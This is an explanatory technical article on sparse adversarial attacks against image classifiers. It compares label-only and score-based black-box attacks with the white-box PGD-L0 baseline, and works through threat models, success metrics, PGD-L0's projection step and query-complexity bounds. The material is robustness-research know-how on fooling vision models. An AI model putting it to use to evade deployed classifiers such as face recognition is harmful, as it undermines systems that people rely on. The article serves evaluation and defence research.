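# Comparing black-box adversarial attacks with white-box baselines such as PGD-L0

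## Attacks, attacker access and pixel budgets

An adversarial example is an image altered so that an image classifier mislabels it, although a person would still recognise what it shows. Researchers use search procedures called attacks to find such alterations and measure how easily a classifier can be fooled. Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, the rates at which the model's output changes with each colour value in the image. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs.

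Papers that propose a new black-box attack often print a white-box result in the same table. For attacks that change only a few pixels, that result commonly comes from PGD-L0 (also written PGD0), a gradient attack that cuts its alteration back to a fixed number of pixels after every step. A recent case comes from Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*. RLGPA is their own attack, and it receives nothing from the model except its top label. They ran it on 200 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, against ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The goal was to make the model output one particular wrong class. Four of their rows read as follows:

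| Attack | What the attacker receives | Queries per image | Median sparsity | Success rate at sparsity 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-L0 | weights and gradients | none | 0.0037 | 97.0% |
| Pointwise | top label | 20,000 | 0.6564 | 0.0% |
| SparseEvo | top label | 20,000 | 0.0070 | 71.5% |
| RLGPA | top label | 20,000 | 0.0034 | 88.5% |

Sparsity is the fraction of the image that the attack changed, so lower is better. RLGPA has the lower median sparsity, but PGD-L0's success rate is 8.5 percentage points higher, so neither attack is better on both measures. Query counts don't help compare them, because PGD-L0 submits no queries to a remote model. Zhou and colleagues label the white-box rows "for reference only".

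### The threat model

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "threat model" for the whole attack setting, defined by the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, and set of allowed changes.

The goal is either untargeted or targeted. Let the classifier return a score $f_r(x)$ for each class $r$ of an image $x$, and let its label be the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a change $\delta$. If $y$ is the correct class, an untargeted attack looks for a $\delta$ with

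$$\arg\max_r f_r(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

and a targeted attack, which aims at a chosen class $t$, looks for a $\delta$ with

$$\arg\max_r f_r(x+\delta) = t.$$

In both cases $x+\delta$ must still be a valid image, and $\delta$ must belong to the permitted set. Some authors define untargeted success against the model's original prediction instead of the true class. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, notes that the definitions agree in the usual experiment, where researchers attack only images that the model labels correctly.

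Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong class. When Zhou and colleagues switched from targeted to untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the median for PGD-L0 fell from 0.0037 to 0.0005, and the median for RLGPA fell from 0.0034 to 0.0004 with a quarter of the queries. Both medians fell by a factor of seven or more, much more than the two attacks differed from each other.

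### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker needs the network's structure and trained weights, according to Mahmood and Rathbun's (2021) survey of black-box attacks, *Back in Black*. With these, a single backward pass through the network gives the direction in which to change each colour value in the image.

A score-based attacker cannot access the model's weights but receives its class scores. The attacker can alter a few pixels, check whether the correct class's score has dropped relative to the highest-scoring other class, and keep the change if it has. Croce and colleagues' Sparse-RS attack works this way. Suya and colleagues subdivide score-based access because many commercial services return scores only for the few most likely classes.

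A decision-based attacker sees only the top label. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition tool that answers only "match" or "no match". Small changes to an image usually have no visible effect, because the label stays the same until the image crosses into another class. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), who introduced SparseEvo in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, point out that a model's owner can limit attackers to this level of access simply by withholding the scores.

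Score-based and decision-based attackers both rely on queries. A query is one input submitted to the attacked model, together with the answer it returns. RLGPA uses one query to check its starting image and one for each candidate image it tries. Real attackers have reason to use few queries, since services limit the rate of requests or charge for them, and a long run of nearly identical images may look suspicious.

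Transfer attacks don't fit on this ladder, because they replace access to the target with access to something similar. In the early version that Mahmood and Rathbun describe, the attacker uses the target model to label a set of images, trains a substitute classifier on them, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and tries the resulting images on the target. Other transfer attacks start from a ready-made public model and don't query the target until the final attempt. Success then depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, so Suya and colleagues classify attackers by the data they hold as well as by the feedback they get. Hybrid attacks combine a substitute with queries to the target, for example by starting a query-based search from an image that already fools the substitute.

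An algorithm's name therefore doesn't specify the attacker's access. PGD-L0 is a white-box attack when run on the target's weights, but the same code run on a substitute model would be part of a transfer attack. The PGD-L0 results in the table above used the target's weights.

### Counting changed pixels

The permitted changes are the remaining part of the threat model. Many attacks alter every pixel by a tiny amount. Sparse attacks alter few pixels, but may give those pixels any colour. Their limit is the L0 budget $k$, the largest number of elements the attacker may change:

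$$\|\delta\|_0 \le k,$$

where $\|\delta\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $\delta$. An "element" may be a pixel or a single colour value, and the choice makes a difference.

A colour image of 224 × 224, the usual size for ImageNet models, has 50,176 pixels, so a budget of 50 pixels covers about 0.1% of them. A change of roughly this size can be enough to fool a model. Vo and colleagues show a traffic light that a model labels as a street sign after SparseEvo has changed 78 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the same image has 150,528 colour values, and a budget of 50 colour values covers about 0.03% of them. A budget of 50 pixels lets an attacker change up to 150 colour values, while a budget of 50 colour values is enough to change all three values in at most 16 pixels. Croce and colleagues call these two different threat models that are "not directly comparable".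 In their tests, Sparse-RS raised the error of a ResNet-50 to 95.8% with a budget of 50 pixels and to 88.8% with a budget of 50 colour values.

Dividing by the total doesn't always make counts of colour values comparable with counts of pixels. Zhou and colleagues divide the number of changed colour values by the total number, and show that this gives the same sparsity as counting pixels if the attack changes all three values of every pixel it touches. For example, 150 out of 150,528 values is the same fraction as 50 out of 50,176 pixels. But RLGPA can restore colour values one at a time, so it may leave a pixel with only its red value changed. At 224 × 224, its median sparsity of 0.0034 means roughly 512 changed colour values, which could be in as few as 171 pixels or as many as 512. SparseEvo switches whole pixels, and its median of 0.0070 means about 351 pixels. We therefore can't tell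 from the medians alone which attack changed fewer pixels.

### Success rate, robust error, median sparsity and queries

An invented example with ten images of 1,000 pixels each shows how the usual numbers are calculated. The model mislabels image 10 before any attack, so the attacker works only on the other nine. The attack changes as few pixels as it can within 1,000 queries, and the experimenter counts a success when it changes 10 or fewer, a sparsity of at most 0.01.

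| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels at the end | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 15 | 40 | 200 | – |
| Queries until the change fits 10 pixels | 50 | 80 | 100 | 150 | 300 | 400 | never | never | never | – |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within its budgets, here 6 of 9, or 67%. Robust error is the model's error rate under attack over all ten images. It includes image 10, so it comes to 7 of 10, or 70%. If $e$ is the model's error rate before the attack, the two are linked by

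$$\text{robust error} = e + (1-e)\times \text{ASR}.$$

The difference is small in the example because the model is accurate. It is larger on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 that Vo and colleagues used labels 76.15% of test images correctly, so an attack that never changed a prediction would still show a robust error of about 24%.

It is worth converting success rates to robust error before comparing papers. Croce and colleagues report a robust error of 81.2% for untargeted PGD-L0 on a ResNet-50 with 50 pixels. Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 74.0% at sparsity 0.001, which is also 50 pixels if the attack changes whole pixels. With an initial error of 24%, that success rate corresponds to a robust error of about 80%. The apparent gap of seven points therefore arises mostly because robust error includes the initial error, though some of the agreement may be luck, since the two teams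 used different test images and perhaps different weights.

The median sparsity in the example is 0.008, because the middle one of the nine attacked images ends with 8 changed pixels. Vo and colleagues prefer the median because outliers hardly affect it. The mean would be 0.032, four times as high, almost entirely because of image 9. Excluding the three failures lowers the median to 0.005, which makes the attack look better.

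Query counts have the same weakness. The six successes took 180 queries on average, with a median of 125. If the three failures are included at the full 1,000 queries each, the mean rises to 453 and the median to 300. Croce and colleagues computed query figures over all images in their adversarial patch experiments because an attack that succeeds only on easy images would otherwise seem to need few queries.

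### Fixed budget or smallest change

Attacks also differ in the problem they set out to solve. A fixed-budget attack takes $k$ as given and tries to cause an error with at most $k$ changed elements. PGD-L0 and Sparse-RS are of this kind. A smallest-change attack requires the error and tries to reduce the number of changed elements:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \|x-\tilde{x}\|_0 \quad \text{such that the model mislabels } \tilde{x}.$$

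Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time, so practical attacks look for a good approximation. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) makes the same distinction among white-box gradient attacks, classing SparseFool and σ-zero as minimising the size of the change and Sparse-PGD as working within a fixed pixel budget.

Label-only sparse attacks usually seek the smallest change because they see only the model's predicted label. An attacker who started from the original image would keep getting the same correct label, with no sign of progress. Pointwise, SparseEvo and RLGPA therefore start from an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants. For a targeted attack, this can be an ordinary photograph of the target class. The attacker then restores parts of the original image, queries the model, and keeps each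 restoration only if the label is still one the attacker wants.

Such an attack holds an adversarial image from its first query to its last, so "success" is meaningful only with a limit on the size of the change. This explains the odd Pointwise row in the first table, where the median image still differs from the original in about two thirds of its values and no image meets the 1% limit. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019), which introduced PGD-L0, provides a white-box example. In one experiment, SparseFool always found an adversarial example when it could change any number of pixels. With a limit of 100 pixels, its success rate was 49.4%, compared with 39.3% for PGD-L0 and 64.0% for CornerSearch, a score-based black-box attack.

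One run of a smallest-change attack gives a success rate for every pixel limit, because the experimenter can count the images whose changes fall below each limit. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each $k$, so Vo and colleagues ran PGD-L0 at several budgets and kept its best results. In *SegPAR*, Song et al. (2026) attack models that label every pixel of a scene. They gave PGD-L0 200 gradient updates at each of five sparsity levels and compared the total of 1,000 with up to 1,000 queries for their own attack, although a gradient update includes a backward pass and a query does not.

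The median sparsity reported for PGD-L0 can thus depend on which budgets the experimenters tried. If they tried 5, 10 and 20 pixels, an image that needed only 6 may be recorded as needing 10. The gap between RLGPA and PGD-L0 in the first table, 0.0034 against 0.0037, is about 15 pixels at 224 × 224. Widely spaced budgets could produce a gap of that size even if the attacks were equally strong.

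## How PGD-L0 works

PGD-L0 is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), a general method for optimising a function within a set of permitted points. PGD repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and, if the step leaves the permitted set, moves to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for PGD as the attack to test image classifiers against, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

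### Ordinary PGD

The attack needs a number to push upwards. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class $y$, which grows as the model becomes less sure of the right answer. If $x^{(i)}$ is the image after $i$ steps, the next image is

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_S\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, f(x^{(i)}))\big)\Big).$$

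The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has an entry for every colour value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every colour value moves by the same small amount $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_S$ then finds the nearest image in the permitted set $S$. Suppose $S$ allows each colour value to differ from the original by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a value started at 0.50 and the step moves it to 0.54, the projection sets it to 0.53. A targeted attack works the same way but lowers the loss for the target class.

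PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed set, which is why PGD-L0 is a fixed-budget attack.

Neural networks have complicated loss functions, so a method that only climbs could easily end on a low peak. Mądry and colleagues tested this for attacks that can change every pixel by a limited amount. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at many different peaks, but their loss values were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones. For this kind of attack, a failed PGD run is therefore fairly good evidence that the model resists gradient attacks, although they couldn't rule out rare, isolated peaks that are much higher.

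### Adding a pixel limit

Croce and Hein kept this scheme in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* and replaced the permitted set. Their attack may change at most $k$ pixels, and a changed pixel may take any valid colour. Each iteration consists of a gradient step and a projection:

$$z = x^{(i)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x L(y, f(x^{(i)}))}{\|\nabla_x L(y, f(x^{(i)}))\|_1}, \qquad x^{(i+1)} = P_k(z).$$

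The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all gradient entries. Dividing by it makes the step's length independent of the gradient's size, which can be tiny when the model is confident. The step size $\eta$ is then the total distance that all colour values move. When Croce and colleagues later ran untargeted PGD-L0 on ImageNet, they set $\eta$ to 0.05 times the number of colour values, so colour values moved by 0.05 on average before the projection.

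The division preserves the relative sizes of the gradient entries, which the sign function in ordinary PGD discards. PGD-L0 needs these sizes to choose which pixels to change. If every colour value moved by the same amount, the sizes of the changes wouldn't show which pixels affect the loss most.

After the gradient step, nearly every pixel has changed and some colour values may lie outside the valid range. The projection $P_k$ must find the nearest image that has valid colours and differs from the original $x$ in at most $k$ pixels. It starts by clipping each colour value $j$ of each pixel $i$ to the valid range:

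$$\hat z_{ij} = \max\{0, \min\{1, z_{ij}\}\}.$$

It then calculates a score for each pixel, which Croce and Hein call the gain:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{3}(z_{ij}-x_{ij})^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{3}(z_{ij}-\hat z_{ij})^2.$$

The first sum is the squared distance from $z$ if the attack restores the pixel's original colour, and the second is the squared distance if it keeps the clipped new colour. The gain is therefore how much smaller the projected image's squared distance from $z$ is if the pixel keeps its change. The attack keeps the clipped colours of the $k$ pixels with the highest gains and restores the rest.

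Sorting is enough to find the exact nearest image, because the pixels don't interact in the distance. If $K$ is the set of pixels that keep their changes, the total squared distance from $z$ is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{3}(z_{ij}-x_{ij})^2 - \sum_{i\in K}\phi_i.$$

The first term is the same for every choice of $K$, so the distance is smallest when $K$ contains the $k$ largest gains. Since the gain adds up all three colour values, $k$ counts pixels here.

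Clipping matters much more for sparse attacks than for attacks that alter every pixel slightly, because a sparse attack relies on a few large changes. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) computed sparse changes for a network trained on ImageNet without enforcing the valid range, and fooled it on almost all images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the finished images to valid colours, the share that fooled the network dropped to 13%. PGD-L0 clips at every step, before it chooses which pixels to change, so the choice takes the limits into account.

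### One step on six pixels

As an invented example, a greyscale image has six pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The budget is $k=2$ and the step size is $\eta=2$. The absolute values of the gradient entries sum to 20, so the attack multiplies each entry by $\eta/20 = 2/20$ to get the step.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
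| Gradient | 3 | 8 | −5 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Step | +0.30 | +0.80 | −0.50 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Value after the step | 0.80 | 1.75 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Value after clipping | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gain | 0.0900 | 0.0775 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
| New image | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Pixels 3 and 1 have the largest gains, so they keep their new values and the other four return to their original values. Pixel 2 has by far the largest gradient, but it is almost white already and can rise by only 0.05. Its gain is $0.80^2 - 0.75^2 = 0.0775$, just below pixel 1's.

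For a grey pixel, the gain simplifies to $\phi = a^2-(a-b)^2 = b(2a-b)$, where $a$ is the move made by the gradient step and $b$ is the move that remains after clipping. Without clipping, $a=b$ and the gain is the squared step. With heavy clipping, the gain is close to $2ab$, which is proportional to the gradient times the room the pixel has to move. That product is the usual estimate of how much the change would raise the loss, so the ranking is sensible for a single step, but repeating it causes problems.

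### Why the search gets stuck

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set of images that ordinary PGD permits is convex, but the set of images with at most $k$ changed pixels is not. With $k=2$, one permitted image might change pixels 1 and 3 and another might change pixels 2 and 5. The image halfway between them changes all four. An attack can't move gradually from one pair of pixels to the other without breaking the limit, so it has to jump.

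The attack also has a huge number of pixel sets to choose from. Six pixels contain only 15 pairs, so an attacker could try them all, but a 224 × 224 ImageNet image contains more than $10^{170}$ sets of 50 pixels. The gradient estimates the effect of small changes around the current image, whereas a sparse attack makes large changes. The effect of changing one pixel can also depend on which others have changed.

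Mathematicians call this scheme iterative hard thresholding when they apply it to other sparse problems. Each iteration takes a gradient step, keeps the $s$ largest entries, and sets the rest to zero. Liu and Barber (2018), in *Between hard and soft thresholding*, note that it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution without strong assumptions, because the sparse set isn't convex. They cite a weaker guarantee for functions that curve in a regular way when restricted to sparse inputs. Under this guarantee, the result with $s$ nonzero entries is at least as good as the best solution with $s/(32\kappa^2)$ entries, where $\kappa \ge 1$ measures how uneven the curvature is. Even when $\kappa=1$, the best case, a budget of 50 only guarantees a result as good as the best solution with one entry. A neural network's loss generally doesn't meet the assumptions, so PGD-L0 lacks even this guarantee.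 It may still do well in practice, but that can only be established by experiment.

A second step on the six pixels shows how an early choice can persist. The attack calculates a new gradient at the new image. Suppose the step is −0.30 for pixel 3 and −0.35 for pixel 5, and that pixel 1 still has the largest gain, which leaves room for only one of the other two. Pixel 3 is already black, but its gain includes the change from the first step because gain is measured from the original image. Pixel 3 was originally 0.20 and is now 0, so the step takes it to −0.30 and its gain is $0.50^2-0.30^2=0.16$. Pixel 5 is still at its original value and has a gain of $0.35^2\approx0.12$, so the attack keeps pixel 3.

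Keeping the change to pixel 5 instead of the change to pixel 3 would probably have been better. If we use the step to approximate the gradient, restoring pixel 3 would lower the loss by about $0.30\times0.20=0.06$, while changing pixel 5 would raise it by about $0.35\times0.35\approx0.12$. The projection instead returns pixel 5 to 0.70, so pixel 5 starts again from its original value in the next step. A pixel that narrowly misses selection at every step therefore never accumulates a change.

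Larger steps make it easier for a new pixel to enter in a single move, and random restarts start the attack from a different set of pixels, but neither removes the problem. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, describe PGD-L0 as very likely to end in a local maximum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall. Their own gradient attack can also get stuck on one set of pixels, so they choose a new set at random whenever the attack is failing and the set has stayed the same for three steps. Croce and colleagues note that PGD gives accurate estimates of robustness for the usual limits on perturbation size, but not for a limit on the number of pixels changed. A failed PGD-L0 run is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed run of ordinary PGD.

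### The 2019 evaluation

Croce and Hein introduced PGD-L0 in a paper mainly about CornerSearch, a score-based attack. CornerSearch first tries eight extreme colours at every pixel, with red, green and blue each set to 0 or 1, and records how each single change affects the scores. This takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels. It then ranks the single changes and draws random combinations from the top 100, favouring the highest-ranked. If none of 1,000 combinations per class works, it allows one more pixel, up to a limit of 50 in these tests. CornerSearch draws each combination afresh from the ranking, so it can't get trapped by an earlier combination as PGD-L0 can.

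They also compared PGD-L0 with SparseFool, a white-box attack by Modas and colleagues. SparseFool avoids the combinatorial problem by minimising the sum of the absolute changes, a convex substitute for the number of changed elements. It approximates the boundary between two classes as a flat surface and crosses it by changing one colour value at a time, starting with the value to which the boundary is most sensitive.

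The main test used the first 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The models were two versions of Network in Network, a convolutional architecture, with accuracies of 99.66% on MNIST and 90.62% on CIFAR-10. PGD-L0 ran for 20 iterations with 10 random restarts at each of ten pixel budgets, or 200 gradient steps per budget and up to 2,000 per image. The budgets ranged from 2 to 20 pixels on MNIST and from 1 to 20 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack, which is 100% minus the robust error.

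On MNIST, PGD-L0 was the strongest attack for budgets of 4 pixels or more. On CIFAR-10, it beat SparseFool and came close to CornerSearch. Running PGD-L0 at one budget took 0.06 seconds per image on MNIST and 0.19 seconds on CIFAR-10, while a full CornerSearch run took 9.8 and 3.6 seconds. Running all ten budgets was still faster than CornerSearch, but on CIFAR-10 it took about twice as long as SparseFool's single run of 1.0 second. Croce and Hein recommended PGD-L0 as a valuable alternative to their slower black-box attack. Because it was fast, they also used it for adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

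Their tests of the trained models show how much the strength of PGD-L0 depends on the model. They attacked 500 images per model, changing at most 15 pixels per image on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the robust accuracy after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Training | PGD-L0 | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST | against small changes to every pixel (L∞) | 60.0% | 0.0% |
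| MNIST | against PGD-L0 | 74.6% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | against PGD-L0 | 54.8% | 46.0% |

The second row is the most worrying because someone who ran only PGD-L0 would conclude that the model withstands 15-pixel changes on 60% of the images, although CornerSearch found a successful change for every image. We would expect this result from gradient masking, where a model's gradients give an attack little useful guidance even though adversarial examples exist, but these numbers alone don't establish the cause. The models trained against PGD-L0 also look more robust under PGD-L0 than under CornerSearch, especially on MNIST, but this is less surprising because they learned to resist PGD-L0 during training.

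The test with a budget of 100 pixels used larger photographs. Croce and Hein took 100 validation images from Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with its classes grouped into nine broad categories, and attacked a ResNet-50. The model labelled 89 of the images correctly. Of those, CornerSearch succeeded on 57 (64.0%), SparseFool on 44 (49.4%) and PGD-L0 on 35 (39.3%). CornerSearch's 22-image lead over PGD-L0 is hard to attribute to chance, but SparseFool's nine-image lead might have changed noticeably with a different sample.

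CornerSearch did better than the other attacks but was much slower. It took 953 seconds per image, against 17 seconds for SparseFool and 13 seconds for PGD-L0 at one budget. The result therefore fits Croce and Hein's description of PGD-L0 as an alternative that needs little computation. It does not support treating PGD-L0 as the upper limit of what an attacker with gradients can do, since SparseFool also uses gradients and did better. Later ImageNet tests with thousands of iterations gave PGD-L0 much higher success rates, but they are hard to compare with this test because the classes, models and settings all differed.

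### From one budget to a curve

Because PGD-L0 needs a separate run for each budget, experimenters who want a curve of success against sparsity have to combine several runs. They can do so in two ways, and the curves may differ. Here is an invented case with five images and four budgets:

| Image | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | success |
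| B | failure | success | failure | success |
| C | failure | failure | success | success |
| D | failure | failure | success | failure |
| E | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| Success rate, each run alone | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate, best result per image | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

The attack on image B succeeded with 5 pixels but failed with 10. A change to 5 pixels is also allowed under a limit of 10, so the failure can only come from the search. The larger budget led the attack to a different set of pixels, where it got stuck. If the experimenters take the best result per image, they count B as a success at every budget from 5 upwards. The success-rate curve then never falls as the budget grows, which is also true of the model's real vulnerability.

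Taking the best result is legitimate, since every counted success is a real adversarial image within the limit. It also gives the attack more attempts at the larger budgets. At $k=20$ in the example, each image has had four runs instead of one. Restarts similarly add attempts within a single budget. If each run independently succeeds with probability 20%, at least one of ten succeeds with probability 89%. Runs on the same image are rarely independent, so the real benefit is usually smaller.

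Experimenters also have to decide how to divide the gradient steps between restarts and iterations. Croce and Hein split 200 steps per budget into 10 restarts of 20 iterations, while Song et al. used 20 restarts of 10 iterations. More restarts let the attack try more starting points, while more iterations per restart let it further improve the pixels it has chosen. The two curves could therefore differ even on the same model.

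## What follows from unequal access, and what does not

In the 2019 tests, CornerSearch often beat PGD-L0, although CornerSearch uses only class scores and PGD-L0 has access to the model's weights. The best possible white-box attack must be at least as strong as any black-box attack, but PGD-L0 may be far from the best.

### The nesting argument

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute its output for any image, so they can run any score-based attack on their own machine. An attacker who receives class scores can read the top label from them, so they can run any label-only attack.

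To state this formally, fix the model, the test images, the goal and the permitted changes. Let $\mathcal{L}_Q$ be the set of label-only attacks that use at most $Q$ queries per image, $\mathcal{S}_Q$ the set of attacks that may use scores within the same limit, and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of white-box attacks. Then $\mathcal{L}_Q \subseteq \mathcal{S}_Q \subseteq \mathcal{W}$. Adding attacks to a set can't lower its maximum, so

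$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{L}_Q}\text{ASR}(A)\;\le\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{S}_Q}\text{ASR}(A)\;\le\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{W}}\text{ASR}(A).$$

The white-box attacker must also have everything else the black-box attacker has, such as photographs of the target class to start from. The last maximum assumes unlimited computation, but copying a known black-box attack takes much less. Anyone with the weights of the ResNet-50 that Zhou and colleagues attacked could run RLGPA on it using about 20,000 forward passes per image.

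The three maxima differ only because queries are limited. A digital image has finitely many permitted versions, so a label-only attacker with unlimited queries could submit them all and find an adversarial example whenever one exists. This is impractical because even changing one pixel of a 32 × 32 image, with 256 levels per colour value, gives about 17 billion candidates.

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale measured in queries. Their reference is the largest error an attacker could cause with full knowledge of the model and unlimited computation. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker reach half of that error with probability at least 99% over the random choice of training data. The querying attacker knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution,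 but not the training set.

Some models take many queries to attack. Głuch and Urbanke studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On a two-dimensional task they constructed, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to achieve a fixed share of the largest possible error. Limited access can therefore be an obstacle even to an attacker with unlimited computation. But their proofs cover synthetic tasks with two classes and a limit on how far the attacker can move an input, so they don't establish how many queries a pixel attack on ImageNet needs.

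### Why PGD-L0's score is not a ceiling

PGD-L0 is one member of $\mathcal{W}$, and RLGPA is one member of $\mathcal{L}_Q$. Neither success rate can exceed the maximum over all white-box attacks, but the inequalities don't determine which of the two is higher. That maximum is the ceiling, and nobody knows it for an ImageNet model. PGD-L0's score, like every other attack's, is a lower bound on the ceiling rather than the ceiling itself.

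CornerSearch fooled the MNIST model that was trained against small changes to every pixel on all the images tested, so a 100% success rate is achievable there. PGD-L0 missed many solutions, but another gradient attack might have found them, so its failures don't show that gradients are useless. An attacker with the weights could also take the pixels CornerSearch chose and use gradients to improve their colours.

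A white-box attacker can run several attacks and keep whichever result works. In the targeted ImageNet test at sparsity 0.01, PGD-L0 succeeded on 194 of 200 images and RLGPA on 177. An attacker who ran both would succeed on between 194 and 200, depending on how many of PGD-L0's six failed images RLGPA succeeds on.

When PGD-L0 outperforms a black-box attack, its lead reflects both the gradient and every other difference between the two algorithms. To measure the gradient's effect alone, an experimenter has to remove the gradient and keep the rest of the attack unchanged.

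### What one query buys

For a 224 × 224 colour image, one backward pass gives all 150,528 gradient entries. A score-based attacker can estimate the entry for colour value $j$ with a finite difference:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j}\approx\frac{J(x+h e_j)-J(x)}{h}.$$

Here $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, such as the correct class's lead over the next class, and $x+he_j$ is the image with only colour value $j$ raised by a small amount $h$. The attacker needs one query for $J(x)$ and one for each colour value, or 150,529 in total. A budget of 10,000 queries covers about one fifteenth of a single gradient. Copying 200 steps of PGD-L0 this way would take about 30 million queries. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) likewise describes most black-box attacks at the time as needing a number of queries proportional to the size of the image.

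Attackers can save queries by moving all colour values at once in random directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimate from $m$ directions:

$$\hat g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{J(x+\mu u_i)-J(x)}{\mu}\,u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and $\mu$ is a small step. The estimate takes $m+1$ queries. On average it equals the gradient of a slightly blurred version of $J$, but any single estimate is noisy. If $g$ is the true gradient, $d$ is the number of colour values and $\mu$ is very small, the expected squared error is

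$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2\approx\frac{d+1}{m}\,\|g\|^2.$$

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran NES, an attack of this type, on ImageNet with 60 samples per step, allowing it to change every pixel by a small amount. With $m=60$, the formula gives an error about 50 times as long as the gradient. NES still succeeded on 99.3% of images against an undefended ResNet-50, and the successful attacks took 1,406 queries on average, less than 1% of the number needed for one finite-difference gradient. A very noisy step still tends to help a little, and the small gains add up over many steps.

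The same noise would harm PGD-L0 far more, because PGD-L0 has to rank the pixels. The error in a single entry of $\hat g$ is about $\|g\|/\sqrt m$, while a typical entry of the true gradient has size $\|g\|/\sqrt d$. With 60 directions, the error is again about 50 times larger, so PGD-L0 would choose its pixels mostly by chance. Reducing the error to the size of a typical entry takes $m\approx d$, or roughly as many queries as finite differences. This may be why Sparse-RS and CornerSearch test pixel changes directly instead of estimating a gradient first.

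A label-only attacker learns even less from each query. One label out of 1,000 carries at most $\log_2 1000\approx10$ bits, and a yes-or-no test, such as whether the model still outputs the target class, carries at most one. A test carries less when its result is predictable. For example, if only one attempted restoration in ten keeps the target label, each test gives about 0.47 bits on average.

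Głuch and Urbanke's general lower bound comes from this kind of counting. After $q$ yes-or-no answers, an attacker who follows fixed rules can have seen at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers, so they can choose between at most $2^q$ ways of changing the images. Suppose that any one way works against at most a share $p$ of the models that training could have produced. The attacker then succeeds with probability at most $2^q p$. To succeed with probability $1-\kappa$, they need

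$$q\ge\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and the attacker must succeed 99% of the time, the bound is 20 queries.

Specifying which 50 pixels to change in a 224 × 224 image takes about 567 bits. If only one set of pixels worked and the attacker had no other clue, they would need at least 567 yes-or-no answers to find it. They would need more answers to find the right colours as well, and fewer if many sets worked. Label-only attacks typically get thousands of queries, so the number of bits probably isn't what limits them. The harder problem is finding queries whose answers are both unpredictable and useful.

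### 2,000 gradient steps against 5,000 queries

Suppose an experimenter runs PGD-L0 with Croce and Hein's 2019 settings and gives a label-only attack 5,000 queries. The PGD-L0 settings come to $20\times10\times10=2{,}000$ gradient steps per image over ten pixel budgets. Which attack had more resources?

The table uses invented but plausible times. A forward pass takes 5 milliseconds, a backward pass takes 10, and a remote service answers a query in 100.

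| Unit | PGD-L0 | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps or queries | 2,000 | 5,000 |
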